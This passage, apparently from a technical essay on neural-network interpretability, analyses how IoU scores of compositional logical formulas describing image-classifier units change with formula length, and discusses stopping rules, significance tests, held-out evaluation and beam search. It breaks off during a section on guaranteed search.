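The union always includes the n locations where the neuron fires. So covering one more of these locations with the formula increases only the numerator, while covering a location where the neuron doesn't fire increases only the denominator.

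Now let an OR step add f firing locations and s silent ones. The new score is (i + f) ÷ (n + e + s), and it is higher than the old one exactly when

(i + f) × (n + e) > i × (n + e + s)

Multiplying out and removing the terms that appear on both sides leaves f × (n + e) > i × s, which is the same as

f ÷ s > i ÷ (n + e)

The right-hand side is the current IoU, so adding locations raises the score exactly when the ratio of firing to silent locations added is greater than the current IoU. If the step adds no silent locations, adding any firing location raises the score.

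AND and AND NOT remove locations, so the inequality reverses. The score rises exactly when the number of firing locations lost, divided by the number of silent locations lost, is less than the current IoU. If a step removes firing locations but no silent ones, the score always falls.

Changing "bed" to "bed OR sofa" adds location 4, where the unit fires, and location 9, where it does not. The ratio of added firing locations to added silent ones is 1, which exceeds the current score of 0.75, so the score rises to 0.8. "Bed OR white" adds the same firing location but two silent ones, 7 and 8. Its ratio is 0.5, which is below 0.75, so the score falls to 0.67.

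The bar for an added concept depends on how well the formula already fits:

| Current IoU | Silent locations allowed per firing location gained | Share of added locations that must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | fewer than 20 | more than 4.8% |
| 0.17 | fewer than 5.9 | more than 14.5% |
| 0.75 | fewer than 1.33 | more than 42.9% |

The required share never goes above half, even for a formula that fits almost perfectly, and it is very low at the scores typical of real units. If a formula has an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept improves it even when the unit is silent at 95 per cent of that concept's locations. The unit fires at only 0.5 per cent of all locations, so this is still a real association, but few people would call the concept a good description of what the unit detects.

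This also affects how we should read exclusions. The "bullring" unit of Mu and Andreas has a ten-concept formula that first joins eight kinds of sports ground and then adds "AND NOT football field" and "AND NOT railing". It scores 0.17, and Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields except football fields. Near that score, removing a group of locations helps whenever the unit fires at fewer than about one in seven of them, which is almost thirty times its overall firing rate. Mu and Andreas may be right, but "AND NOT football field" could also improve the formula if the unit responded to football fields quite often, only less often than to the rest of the formula's mask. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the firing rate in the excluded locations.

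The rule can also recover information from published scores. In La Rosa and Gilpin's example, a unit scores 0.036 with "(table OR sink) AND white" and 0.040 with "(white AND table) OR sink". The second formula is more general and adds the sinks that are not white. After an OR-like addition, the new score always lies between the old score and the ratio f ÷ s. Since the score rose to 0.040, the added locations must include more than one firing location for every 25 silent ones, allowing for rounding. The unit therefore fires on some sinks that are not white, which the lower-scoring formula excludes.

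### Rising and falling along one chain

Because the ratio can be different at every step, a chain can pass through several peaks. The following chain holds by logic, not just on the data:

| Formula | Length | Firing locations gained | Silent locations gained | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (bed AND bedroom) AND NOT sofa | 3 | – | – | 0.75 |
| bedroom AND NOT sofa | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
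| bedroom OR sofa | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

From top to bottom, the formulas become steadily more general, but the score falls, rises and falls again. The formulas get shorter and then longer. A search starting at the top of this chain and stopping at the first drop in score would not show that "bedroom" scores better than "bedroom AND NOT sofa".

Older systems had the same problem. *Inductive logic programming at 30* describes TILDE, a program that learns decision trees and keeps specialising a rule as long as each step improves it. TILDE can get stuck with a poor rule when the good one is long and the steps towards it bring no improvement. The usual remedy is to look several steps ahead, which makes learning take more computation.

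A formula with a low score may even have more extensions that improve it. "Sofa" has the worst fit of the four concepts, at 0.20, but five of its nine one-step extensions raise the score, compared with one of nine for "bed". Adding "bed" with OR raises the score for "sofa" to 0.80, and then adding "bedroom" with AND raises it to 1.

A change that lowers a formula's score can sometimes be a step towards a better formula. "Bedroom" scores 0.67. Restricting it to "bedroom AND sofa" leaves only location 4 and lowers the score to 0.25, but adding "OR bed" then gives a perfect fit. A search that rejected "bedroom AND sofa" for its low score would still find "bedroom AND white", which also fits perfectly and is shorter. But if the unit turned out to fire at a brown sofa in a bedroom, "bedroom AND white" would drop to 0.80, while "(bedroom AND sofa) OR bed" would still score 1.

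## How much fit is gained as formulas grow longer

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best possible score, because shorter formulas are still allowed. In the twelve-location example, the best single concept is "bed", which scores 0.75, and the best formula with up to two concepts is "bedroom AND white", which scores 1.

The best score therefore never falls as the maximum length increases, whatever the unit responds to. It will usually rise even for a unit with no clear role, because some of the thousands of combinations will match the unit's mask slightly better than any single label does. The size of the rise and the length at which it stops are therefore more informative than the fact that the score rises.

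### The curve for an image classifier

Mu and Andreas measured this curve in 2020 for all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs. They probed the units with images from ADE20K, another collection of scenes, for which Broden supplies 1,105 concepts. Their beam search kept the ten best formulas at each length and extended only those.

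The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68 per cent. Formulas with more than ten concepts added little more. Mu and Andreas call the increase statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because no unit's best score can fall as formulas grow longer, so the hypothesis of no increase is false if even one unit improves.

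A mean of 0.099 is still low. If a unit's mask and its formula's mask are the same size, a score of 0.099 means that the formula's mask covers 18 per cent of the locations where the unit fires, up from 11 per cent at 0.059.

Some units gain much more than the average. The "bullring" unit, number 106 in the layer, scores 0.05 with one concept, 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The second and third concepts add 0.035 each on average, and the next seven add about 0.007 each. The ten-concept formula has two exclusions and eight places for sport: bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court. The first few are enough to correct the impression that the unit detects bullrings, and most of the others only add examples of the same idea.

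Beam search can miss better formulas, so all these scores are lower bounds on what each length allows. The loss is tiny at length three, where La Rosa and Gilpin compared a beam of five with guaranteed best formulas and found different results for 9 per cent of ResNet-18 units. On those units, the best formulas had a mean IoU of 0.077, compared with 0.073 for beam search, which changes the average over the whole layer by less than 0.001. The loss could be larger at length ten, because the search has more chances to discard a useful partial formula.

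### Why most added concepts contribute little

By the ratio rule, a concept that doesn't overlap with the formula can raise a score of 0.059 if it brings one firing location for every sixteen silent ones. Many concepts meet that condition, so a search nearly always finds something to add. The gain may be minute, though. Suppose the unit and the formula together cover U locations and have an IoU of J. Adding f firing and s silent locations with OR changes the score by

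gain = (f − J × s) ÷ (U + s)

In an invented example with typical sizes, a unit fires at 1,000 locations and a formula covers 1,000, with 111 of them shared by both. U is then 1,889, and J is 111/1,889, or about 0.059.

| Firing locations added | Silent locations added | New IoU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 0.0591 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.0633 | 0.0046 |
| 60 | 140 | 0.0843 | 0.0255 |

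In Mu and Andreas's results, adding nine concepts to a formula raises mean fit by 0.040, or about 0.0044 per concept. That is close to the value in the middle row, where the unit is inactive at nine tenths of the added locations.

Gains also tend to shrink as the formula grows. The search picks the most helpful concepts early, and each addition enlarges U, so a later concept of the same size raises the score less. As the score rises, a new concept also needs a higher ratio of firing to silent locations to improve it. At a score of 0.099, it needs one firing location for every ten silent ones.

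Mu and Andreas connect the flattening after ten concepts with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that few units detect more than ten different concepts. The connection is loose, because a curve that flattens at ten doesn't show how many concepts a unit detects. Arithmetic alone makes gains shrink, and the formula for unit 106 has eight labels for what a person would call one concept.

Gains don't always shrink as a formula grows. Suppose a unit in the twelve-location example fires at locations 4 to 8. The best single concepts, "bedroom" and "white", each score 0.375. "Bedroom OR white" scores 0.625, and "(bedroom OR white) AND NOT bed" scores 1. The second concept adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.375, so one small gain doesn't prove that the curve has levelled off.

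### Results for other networks

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on several networks. Besides IoU, they measured coverage, the share of the unit's firing locations that the formula covers, and detection accuracy, the share of the formula's locations where the unit fires. Each entry below gives the mean at length one, then at length three.

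| Network and probing images | IoU | Coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ADE20K | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| AlexNet, ADE20K | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| DenseNet-161, ADE20K | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, Pascal | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, ADE20K | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

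(Pascal is another annotated image collection, and ImageNet is a collection that people use to train object classifiers.)

On the first ResNet-18, formulas with three concepts improve fit by about 0.03, compared with the 0.04 that Mu and Andreas found with ten. These figures are coarsely rounded, but most of the improvement seems to come by the third concept.

The AlexNet row looks impossible, because IoU rises while both other measures fall. For a single unit it would be impossible, since the three are linked:

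1 ÷ IoU = 1 ÷ coverage + 1 ÷ detection accuracy − 1

Averages over many units can behave differently, because IoU is low whenever either coverage or detection accuracy is low. A label with a coverage of 0.30 and a detection accuracy of 0.04 has an IoU of only 0.037, while a formula with 0.10 for both has an IoU of 0.053. La Rosa and colleagues report that most of the single labels are scenes, which cover whole photographs and so tend to have high coverage but low detection accuracy. Both measures also vary less between AlexNet units at length three. Longer formulas therefore seem to help partly by balancing the two measures better, without accounting for much more of what the units do.

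La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. A unit that fires at random at a share p of all locations gives a rough idea of how much. It fires at about the same share of any large group of locations, so its best formula is one that holds everywhere, which has an IoU of p. At the usual threshold, p is 0.005, far below both 0.059 and 0.099. But real units fire in compact patches, and the average scene label in Broden has only 38 images, so a few patches can match a rare label by accident much better than this calculation suggests. This is one reason to check long formulas on images that the search didn't use.

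Chance contributes more to the fit when a unit's mask is large. La Rosa and colleagues also split each unit's activations into five ranges. In the lowest range of ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.27, yet 93 per cent of the units they sampled had generic labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range. Running the search on an untrained network would therefore give a useful baseline for any curve of IoU against formula length.

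Three concepts has become the usual limit, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations* keeps to it. Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to longer formulas. On a version of ADE20K with 847 concepts, La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search took 0.19 minutes per unit for three concepts and 0.42 minutes for twenty, while an earlier method took 0.62 and 26.63 minutes. They don't report scores for these lengths. They keep formulas short because they think long ones wouldn't help people understand a unit.

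### The ceiling set by the vocabulary

Even if formulas can be any length, the best score may stay well below 1, because a unit may fire at only some of the locations that have identical concept labels, and no formula can tell those locations apart.

We can work out the best possible score from the cells alone. For each labelled cell, we divide the number of firing locations by the number of silent ones. We then add cells to the mask from the highest ratio to the lowest, and stop when the next ratio is no higher than the current score.

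The ratio rule explains why this works. Let J be the best score that any set of cells can reach. Adding a cell with a ratio above J to the best mask, or removing one with a ratio below J, would raise the score above J, which is impossible. The best mask therefore contains every cell with a ratio above J and none with a ratio below it.

Suppose the unit in the example fires only at locations 1, 2 and 4:

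| Cell added | Firing | Silent | Ratio | Score of the mask so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5, 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7, 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

"Bed", "bedroom" and "white" each score 0.50, and "bedroom AND white" scores 0.75, the highest score any formula can reach here. Adding a third concept can't raise the score because location 3 has exactly the same labels as locations 1 and 2, so no formula can tell them apart.

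A unit can have a clear role and still have a low ceiling. Suppose a unit fires at every headboard and nowhere else, but the dataset has no label for headboards. If headboards make up a fifth of the locations labelled "bed, bedroom, white" and occur only there, the ceiling is 0.2. A longer formula can't raise the score above that, but adding "headboard" to the vocabulary would give a perfect score with one concept.

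La Rosa and Gilpin write that the maximum IoU would converge to 1 if formulas could grow without limit. That is true of the optimistic estimate that guides their search, but actual scores can't exceed the ceiling. The estimate can count the overlaps of many concepts without counting the locations those concepts also cover where the neuron is inactive.

Left-to-right formulas may not reach the ceiling. If the example's unit fires at locations 5 to 9, the ceiling is 1, but the best left-to-right formula, "((bedroom OR white) AND NOT bed) OR sofa", also covers location 4 and scores 0.83. Formulas that allow free nesting and repeated concepts can always reach the ceiling by describing each cell in turn, but with 1,105 concepts a single cell might take more than a thousand terms.

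Computing the ceiling requires only a count of firing and silent locations for each combination of labels, and it would make the published curves easier to interpret. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, mistakes by the units or concepts missing from Broden could account for the behaviour their formulas don't explain. If a unit scores 0.10 and its ceiling is 0.12, longer formulas can barely improve the fit. If its ceiling is 0.60, another formula over the same labels would fit much better, though it may be too long to read.

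IoU scores also depend on how the labelled concepts are outlined. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* compares human annotations of ADE20K with masks that a segmentation model produced for the same list of concepts. For the highest range of activations in a ResNet-18, three-concept formulas had a mean IoU of 0.070 with the human masks and 0.079 with the model's, with the same maximum formula length in both cases.

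### Why the language model's curve keeps rising

In the language model that Mu and Andreas studied, scores were still increasing past length 30, probably because the ceiling is so high. Each location is one of 10,000 sentence pairs, and the vocabulary has more than 4,000 concepts, mostly common words that may occur in the first or the second sentence. Few pairs contain exactly the same words, so nearly every cell must hold a single location. The ceiling is therefore close to 1 for any unit, even one that fires at random, and each word added to a formula can bring in or exclude a few more pairs. Image cells are much larger, since thousands of pixels on one bed can carry identical labels.

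The language units also fire more often. Mu and Andreas kept only units active for at least 5 per cent of the pairs, so a formula that holds for most pairs can score well. One five-concept formula has an IoU of 0.586, but it requires little more than a noun in the first sentence, and Mu and Andreas describe the unit's role as unclear.

Some evidence suggests that the extra fit is informative for image units. Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs where each unit fires. Units with a higher IoU tended to fire when the network was more accurate. This correlation was 0.31 for formulas of length ten and weaker for shorter ones. There would be little reason to expect it to strengthen with length if longer formulas only added accidental matches.

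In the language model the correlation was negative, at −0.60 for length three, and weakened as formulas grew longer. Mu and Andreas think short formulas in this model pick out units that follow crude shortcuts, such as predicting a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains "nobody". Longer formulas can also fit units that do something less crude, so a high score no longer distinguishes the units that follow shortcuts.

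### Labels that belong to only one unit

Longer formulas also make it rarer for two units to receive the same label. Mu and Andreas counted how many units shared each label, and what percentage of the labels belonged to just one unit:

| Maximum length | Unique labels, images | Unique labels, language | Units per label, images | Units per label, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 39% | 2.61 | 3.30 |
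| 3 | 97% | 86% | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With formulas of length one, the 512 image units have only about 196 different labels. Fifteen units are labelled "pool table" and ten "bed". Mu and Andreas take the increase in unique labels with longer formulas as a sign that units are considerably more specialised than single labels suggest.

Much of the increase in unique labels would occur anyway, because longer formulas provide many more labels to choose from. If 512 units were assigned labels at random, with every label equally likely, a list of about 8,500 would be enough to make 97 per cent of the assigned labels unique, and there are about 12.1 billion formulas of length three. With the 1,105 single concepts, random assignment would make 79 per cent unique, far more than the 42 per cent that Mu and Andreas found. So the sharing at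 length one is a real pattern in the units, but the larger number of labels is enough to explain why it disappears at length three.

Two units that behave almost identically can also receive different formulas. In the example, the original unit fires at locations 1 to 4. Suppose a second unit fires at those locations and location 9. The best single label for both is "bed". With two concepts, the best formula is "bedroom AND white" for the first unit and "bed OR sofa" for the second, so both labels are now unique.

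Something similar probably happens in the real network. Three units have the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop", which count as different labels even though they share two of their three concepts. With billions of formulas available, it is more surprising that four units share "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)". A more direct test of specialisation would compare the units' own masks. In the example, the two units' masks have an IoU of 0.8, regardless of the length of their formulas.

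## Deciding whether a longer formula is justified

A higher IoU alone can't justify a longer formula, because the best score never falls as the maximum length rises. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single labels with three-concept formulas for the 512 units of a ResNet-18 layer, and the longer formula had the higher IoU for 99.8 per cent of them. Researchers therefore need a second criterion to weigh against the gain in fit when deciding whether to add a concept.

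### A fixed maximum length

The usual solution is to fix a maximum length in advance, which La Rosa and Gilpin put at 3 to 10 concepts in practice. They justify the limit by readability but cite no study of how well people understand formulas of different lengths. Mu and Andreas analysed formulas with ten concepts but shortened most of the image formulas in their illustrations to three "for clarity". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* compares how interpretable people find explanations from different methods, but doesn't compare different lengths. A more useful study would give people formulas with one, three and ten concepts and ask them to predict which new images make the unit fire.

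The number of concepts is only a rough guide to a formula's readability. A list of eight sports grounds is easy to understand, but readers can easily misread "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which has only three concepts.

A fixed maximum also treats all units alike, although some need more concepts than others. Makinwa and colleagues replaced it with a stopping rule based on detection accuracy, which they define as the share of images containing the formula in which the unit fires somewhere inside the formula's mask. (The detection accuracy in the previous section counts locations instead of images.) Their search still ranks formulas by IoU but stops when adding another concept no longer raises detection accuracy. With this rule, 245 of the 512 units kept a single label. Makinwa and colleagues inspected these units by hand and judged that for 179 the single label captured the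 same idea as the usual longer formula.

The rule can stop too early, though. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe an invented unit that fires for every dog and cat in a small set of animal pictures. Because it fires for all the dogs, "dog" already has perfect detection accuracy, and "dog OR cat" can't improve on it. The rule would therefore stop at "dog", even though adding "cat" raises the IoU from 0.67 to 1.

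### Reporting the best formula at each length

Researchers can avoid choosing a length by reporting the best formula at every length. A formula belongs on this list, called the Pareto front, if no shorter formula fits at least as well and no formula of the same length fits better. For the original unit in the twelve-location example, the front contains "bed" (0.75) and "bedroom AND white" (1.00). Three-concept formulas can't improve on a perfect score, so none belongs on the front.

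The front shows how much fit readers give up by choosing a shorter formula. But on real data it will probably have an entry at almost every length, because some longer combination nearly always fits slightly better, so someone still has to decide which length to use.

Stopping when the gains become small can be too early, because a third concept sometimes adds more than the second, as in the unit we saw earlier. Percentage gains are also misleading, because a layer with worse labels can have the larger gain. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) report mean IoU for two layers of ResNet-18. Between one and three concepts, it rises from 0.058 to 0.085 (46 per cent) in the last convolutional layer, and from 0.012 to 0.024 (94 per cent) in an earlier layer, where even the higher score is well below the conventional cut-off of 0.04.

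### Charging for each added concept

We can also treat a formula as part of a compressed record of where the unit fires. The record consists of the formula and a list of corrections, both measured in bits. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. A longer formula is justified if it shortens the corrections enough to make the whole record shorter. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle.

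With 1,105 concepts and three operators, the first concept takes log₂ 1,105, or about 10.1 bits, to specify. Each later concept, together with its operator, takes about log₂ (3 × 1,104), or 11.7 bits.

In the twelve-location example, "bed" misses location 4. Correcting this means picking out one of the nine locations that "bed" does not cover, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. "Bedroom AND white" needs no correction, but its second concept is one of three remaining concepts, joined by one of three operators, so adding it also takes log₂ 9 bits and the two descriptions have the same total length.

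Suppose we double the resolution of the same photographs, so that every location becomes two. Correcting "bed" now means picking two locations from eighteen, which takes 7.3 bits, while adding the extra concept still takes 3.2. The longer formula therefore gives the shorter total description, although we have learned nothing new about the unit.

Real images have the same problem on a much larger scale. Take the invented unit from the previous section, which fires at 1,000 of 200,000 locations, and add a typical concept with 20 firing and 180 silent locations. This shortens the corrections by about 64 bits. If the proportions stay the same, the saving grows with the number of observations. Makinwa and colleagues used 22,210 images, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 produces a 7 by 7 map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives these results:

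| What we count as one observation | Number of observations | Bits saved | Cost of the concept in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pixel | 1.1 billion | 350,000 | 11.7 |
| A value in the activation map | 1.1 million | 350 | 11.7 |
| An image | 22,210 | 7 | 11.7 |

If every pixel counts as independent evidence, the penalty for adding a concept is negligible. But the enlarged map contains about a thousand pixels for every value that the network computed, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Even separate values are not independent when they come from the same bed. If we count only images, the concept doesn't improve the fit enough to outweigh its penalty. The right number of independent observations is probably somewhere between the last two rows, and the penalty is of little use until someone estimates that number.

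The number of bits a formula takes also depends on which words the vocabulary contains. The ten-concept formula for the "bullring" unit takes about 115 bits. A label for "sports field" would take about 10, and might describe the unit nearly as well.

### Testing formulas on other images

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating a description on different data from those used to find it. For formulas, this means choosing the best one at each length on half of the images and scoring it on the other half. A longer formula that scored higher only by chance should lose its advantage on the second half. Each image must go entirely into one half, because otherwise neighbouring pixels from the same bed would end up in both.

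New images can also support a longer formula. In the example's bedroom photograph, "white" holds exactly where the unit fires, so a search using only this photograph would find a perfect one-concept label. The white wall at locations 7 and 8 shows that this label is too broad, and "bedroom AND white" corrects it.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far scores on a probing dataset can be from the scores that unlimited data would give. For IoU, their margin is

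margin = √( ln(2 × number of candidates ÷ δ) ÷ (2n) )

Here n is the number of independent observations in the union of the two masks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every candidate is within this margin of its true score. The table gives the margin for δ = 0.05, first with 10 million pixels as the independent observations and then with 22,210 images.

| Length | Candidate formulas | Margin, counting pixels | Margin, counting images |
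|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.0007 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 12.1 billion | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| 10 | about 5 × 10³⁴ | 0.0020 | 0.043 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate formulas because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Going from one concept to three multiplies the number of formulas by 11 million but widens the margin by only 59 per cent. Whether we count pixels or images as observations makes a much bigger difference. The mean gain for ResNet-18 from one concept to three is 0.027, which far exceeds the margins if we count pixels. If we count images, the gain is smaller than the sum of the margins for the two lengths, which is 0.041.

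The gain may still be real, because the margin covers the worst case and typical errors should be smaller. But the calculation shows that millions of pixels provide much less certainty than one might expect.

Splitting the images also has drawbacks. Broden includes labels with as few as ten images, which leaves about five in each half. If researchers use the second half to choose the length, they also need a third set of images for an unbiased final score. And a split can't test combinations that are missing from the whole collection, such as a sofa bed labelled as both a sofa and a bed.

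*CoSy* avoids the last problem by generating new images from the description and comparing the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. For ResNet-18 output units, whose correct labels are known, the correct description scored 0.98 on average and a random baseline description scored 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. However, the test generates only images that match the description. If a unit fires equally for beds and sofas, "bed" should score as well as "bed OR sofa", so the test can't show that the longer formula is more complete.

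### Comparing formulas with chance

A search through billions of formulas will find a fairly good match for almost any mask. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that the risk of false discoveries grows with the number and complexity of possible explanations. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

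We can measure this risk in the twelve-location example, where there are 495 ways to choose four firing locations. The table shows how many of these patterns have a formula that fits them at least as well as "bed" fits the real unit, and how many have a formula that fits them perfectly.

| Maximum length | Patterns with a best score of at least 0.75 | Patterns with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
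| 1 | 9 (1.8%) | 0 |
| 2 | 36 (7.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| 3 | 53 (10.7%) | 4 (0.8%) |

A score of 0.75 is therefore quite unusual for a single concept but much less so for a formula with up to three concepts. The real unit reaches 1.00 with two concepts, and its own pattern is the only one of the 495 that does. Here the longer formula is better supported than "bed", even after allowing for the larger search.

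Real datasets have too many patterns to list, but researchers can shuffle the unit's masks many times and run the whole search on each shuffled version. The p-value, which is the estimated probability that chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the real one, is then

p = (1 + shuffled runs that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all shuffled runs)

When shuffling the data for comparison, it is better to pair each image's complete activation mask with another image's labels than to move single pixels. This preserves the shapes of the unit's compact patches. Moving single pixels would break up the patches and make the real mask look special merely because it has them. To test whether a third concept is justified, researchers should compare the gain from adding it with the gain from adding a third concept in the shuffled runs.

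Another baseline is an untrained network, whose units still match colour labels. A trained unit's formula is weak evidence of what the network learned if it fits no better than the formulas of untrained units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further comparisons, including partly trained networks and random rotations of a layer's outputs. Bau and colleagues had already used a rotation in 2017, but only with single labels.

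### INVERT and its significance test

INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, builds formulas and tests their statistical significance. It uses labels for whole images rather than individual pixels. Its score, AUC, is the probability that the unit is more active for a random image that satisfies the formula than for a random image that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The user sets the formula's length, and a beam search then looks for the formula with the highest AUC.

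Bykov and colleagues varied formula length from one to five for 50 units in each of four image classifiers, using ImageNet images. Without further restrictions, a single class generally scored highest. ImageNet's classes do not overlap, so the AUC of two classes joined by OR is close to the average of their separate scores, and adding a weaker class usually lowers it.

Longer formulas became useful when Bykov and colleagues required formulas to cover a minimum share of images. For one ResNet-18 unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3 per cent of images and had an AUC of 0.96. A broader three-concept formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars covered 1.6 per cent, but its AUC was only 0.82. Bykov and colleagues call this the trade-off between simplicity and precision. A different reason to add concepts, then, is to describe more of what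 the unit responds to.

On ADE20K, by contrast, where labels overlap, AUC for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 rose from 0.896 with one concept to 0.997 with two, while the mean IoU of the same formulas fell from 0.006 to 0.002. This is probably because AND can pick out a handful of images, and a formula that holds only in the image that activates the unit most has a perfect AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues found that IoU passes their basic checks but AUC fails them. These checks test whether a measure's score changes when half of a concept's labels are missing or when there are many extra ones.

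INVERT tests a formula's significance with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether activations differ between images that satisfy the formula and images that don't. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005.

The test assumes that the researcher chose the formula before seeing the data, but INVERT reports the best formula from a search. Its ImageNet vocabulary has 1,473 concepts, and for a unit that responded at random, about 74 of them should pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Bykov and colleagues describe no correction for this. Their stronger results would probably remain significant after one. The recreational vehicle formula covers about 150 images, so its AUC of 0.96 is more than 19 standard deviations above chance. But this only shows that the whole formula does better than chance,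 not that adding "garbage truck" improved it.

Little later work seems to test formula length against chance or on separate images. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) comes fairly close by applying the Mann–Whitney test to the labels of individual units, including some labels that join two concepts. One unit labelled "sky and snowy mountain" was active for 95 per cent of matching images and 39 per cent of others. Other units in the network are labelled just "snowy mountain", but the test doesn't compare the two labels on one unit, so we can't tell whether "sky" was needed.

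Other recent tests have different purposes. *LINE* (2026) tests whether one description method scores higher than others, including INVERT. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) calculates p-values for neuron-concept pairs, assuming that scores for different concepts are independent. That assumption would clearly fail for formulas, since "bed" and "bed OR sofa" share most of their mask.

### Using the network's accuracy as a guide

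All these criteria measure how well a formula matches the unit. An external guide is the network's accuracy on inputs where the unit fires. Mu and Andreas found that this accuracy correlated with IoU at 0.31 for images, where the correlation was strongest for long formulas, and at −0.60 for language, where it was strongest for short ones.

Choosing the length with the strongest correlation would be a mistake, because the correlation compares units with each other at a given length and can't show that any particular unit needs ten concepts. A correlation of 0.31 also means that IoU accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in accuracy between units. Some of that 10 per cent may come from the images, since a scene full of distinctive objects is easy both to label and to classify.

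The best length would also differ between the two networks, with long formulas for the image network and short ones for the language network. The best length for detecting the language model's crude shortcuts may be too short to describe everything else a unit does.

Whether a longer formula is justified depends on how we measure fit, even for the same image classifier. Makinwa and colleagues repeated the comparison on images where the unit fires and its formula holds. Moving from one concept to three raised the correlation between IoU and the classifier's accuracy from 0.04 to 0.12, but lowered the correlation between detection accuracy and the classifier's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.49. They take the drop as support for shorter formulas, but it could equally reflect the preference for narrow labels that makes their stopping rule leave out "cat".

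Changing an image can test an individual concept more directly. Mu and Andreas found that the unit with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network predicted "grotto" instead, as did several other networks. The shorter formula "water OR river" gives no reason to expect this change, so the result supports including "NOT blue". The support is limited because blue water also affects other units. The evidence would be stronger if the unit's own activation fell when only the colour of the water changed.

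## Which formulas beam search misses and how the best one can be guaranteed

To decide whether a longer formula is worth its extra concepts, we need to know the best formula at each length. Most published formulas come from beam search, which scores only a small fraction of the possible formulas and can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (ICML 2026) developed the first method guaranteed to find the best formula, which also let them measure how often beam search misses it.

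### Beam search on the twelve locations

Beam search starts by scoring each concept on its own and keeping the few that score highest. It extends each of these with every other concept and every operator, keeps the highest-scoring results, and repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length. The number of formulas it keeps in each round is the beam width.

With a width of one, the search keeps only "bed", which scores 0.75. It then scores the nine two-concept formulas that start with "bed", the best of which is "bed OR sofa" at 0.80. It never scores "bedroom AND white", which fits the unit perfectly, because it dropped both "bedroom" and "white" in the first round. A width of two fixes this, because "bedroom" and "white" tie for second place at 0.67, and keeping either one leads to "bedroom AND white".

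If we allow a third concept, the narrow search also reaches a perfect score, with "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom". But this formula is longer than necessary and reads quite differently from "bedroom AND white".

Beam search can't go back to a formula it has dropped, so it misses any good formula whose first part fits poorly without the rest. A wider beam makes this less common, but no fixed width rules it out. On Broden, with 1,198 concepts, a beam of width five scores about 54,000 of the 15 billion formulas with up to three concepts, or one in 290,000.

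### Ruling out formulas without scoring them

Scoring all 15 billion formulas for a single unit would take years, so a search that is guaranteed to find the best one has to rule out nearly all the others without scoring them.

A search can discard formulas without missing the best one as long as it never underestimates their scores, even if it sometimes overestimates them. Computer scientists call such estimates admissible. For example, if the search has already found a formula that scores 0.10 and estimates that another scores at most 0.09, it can safely discard the second.

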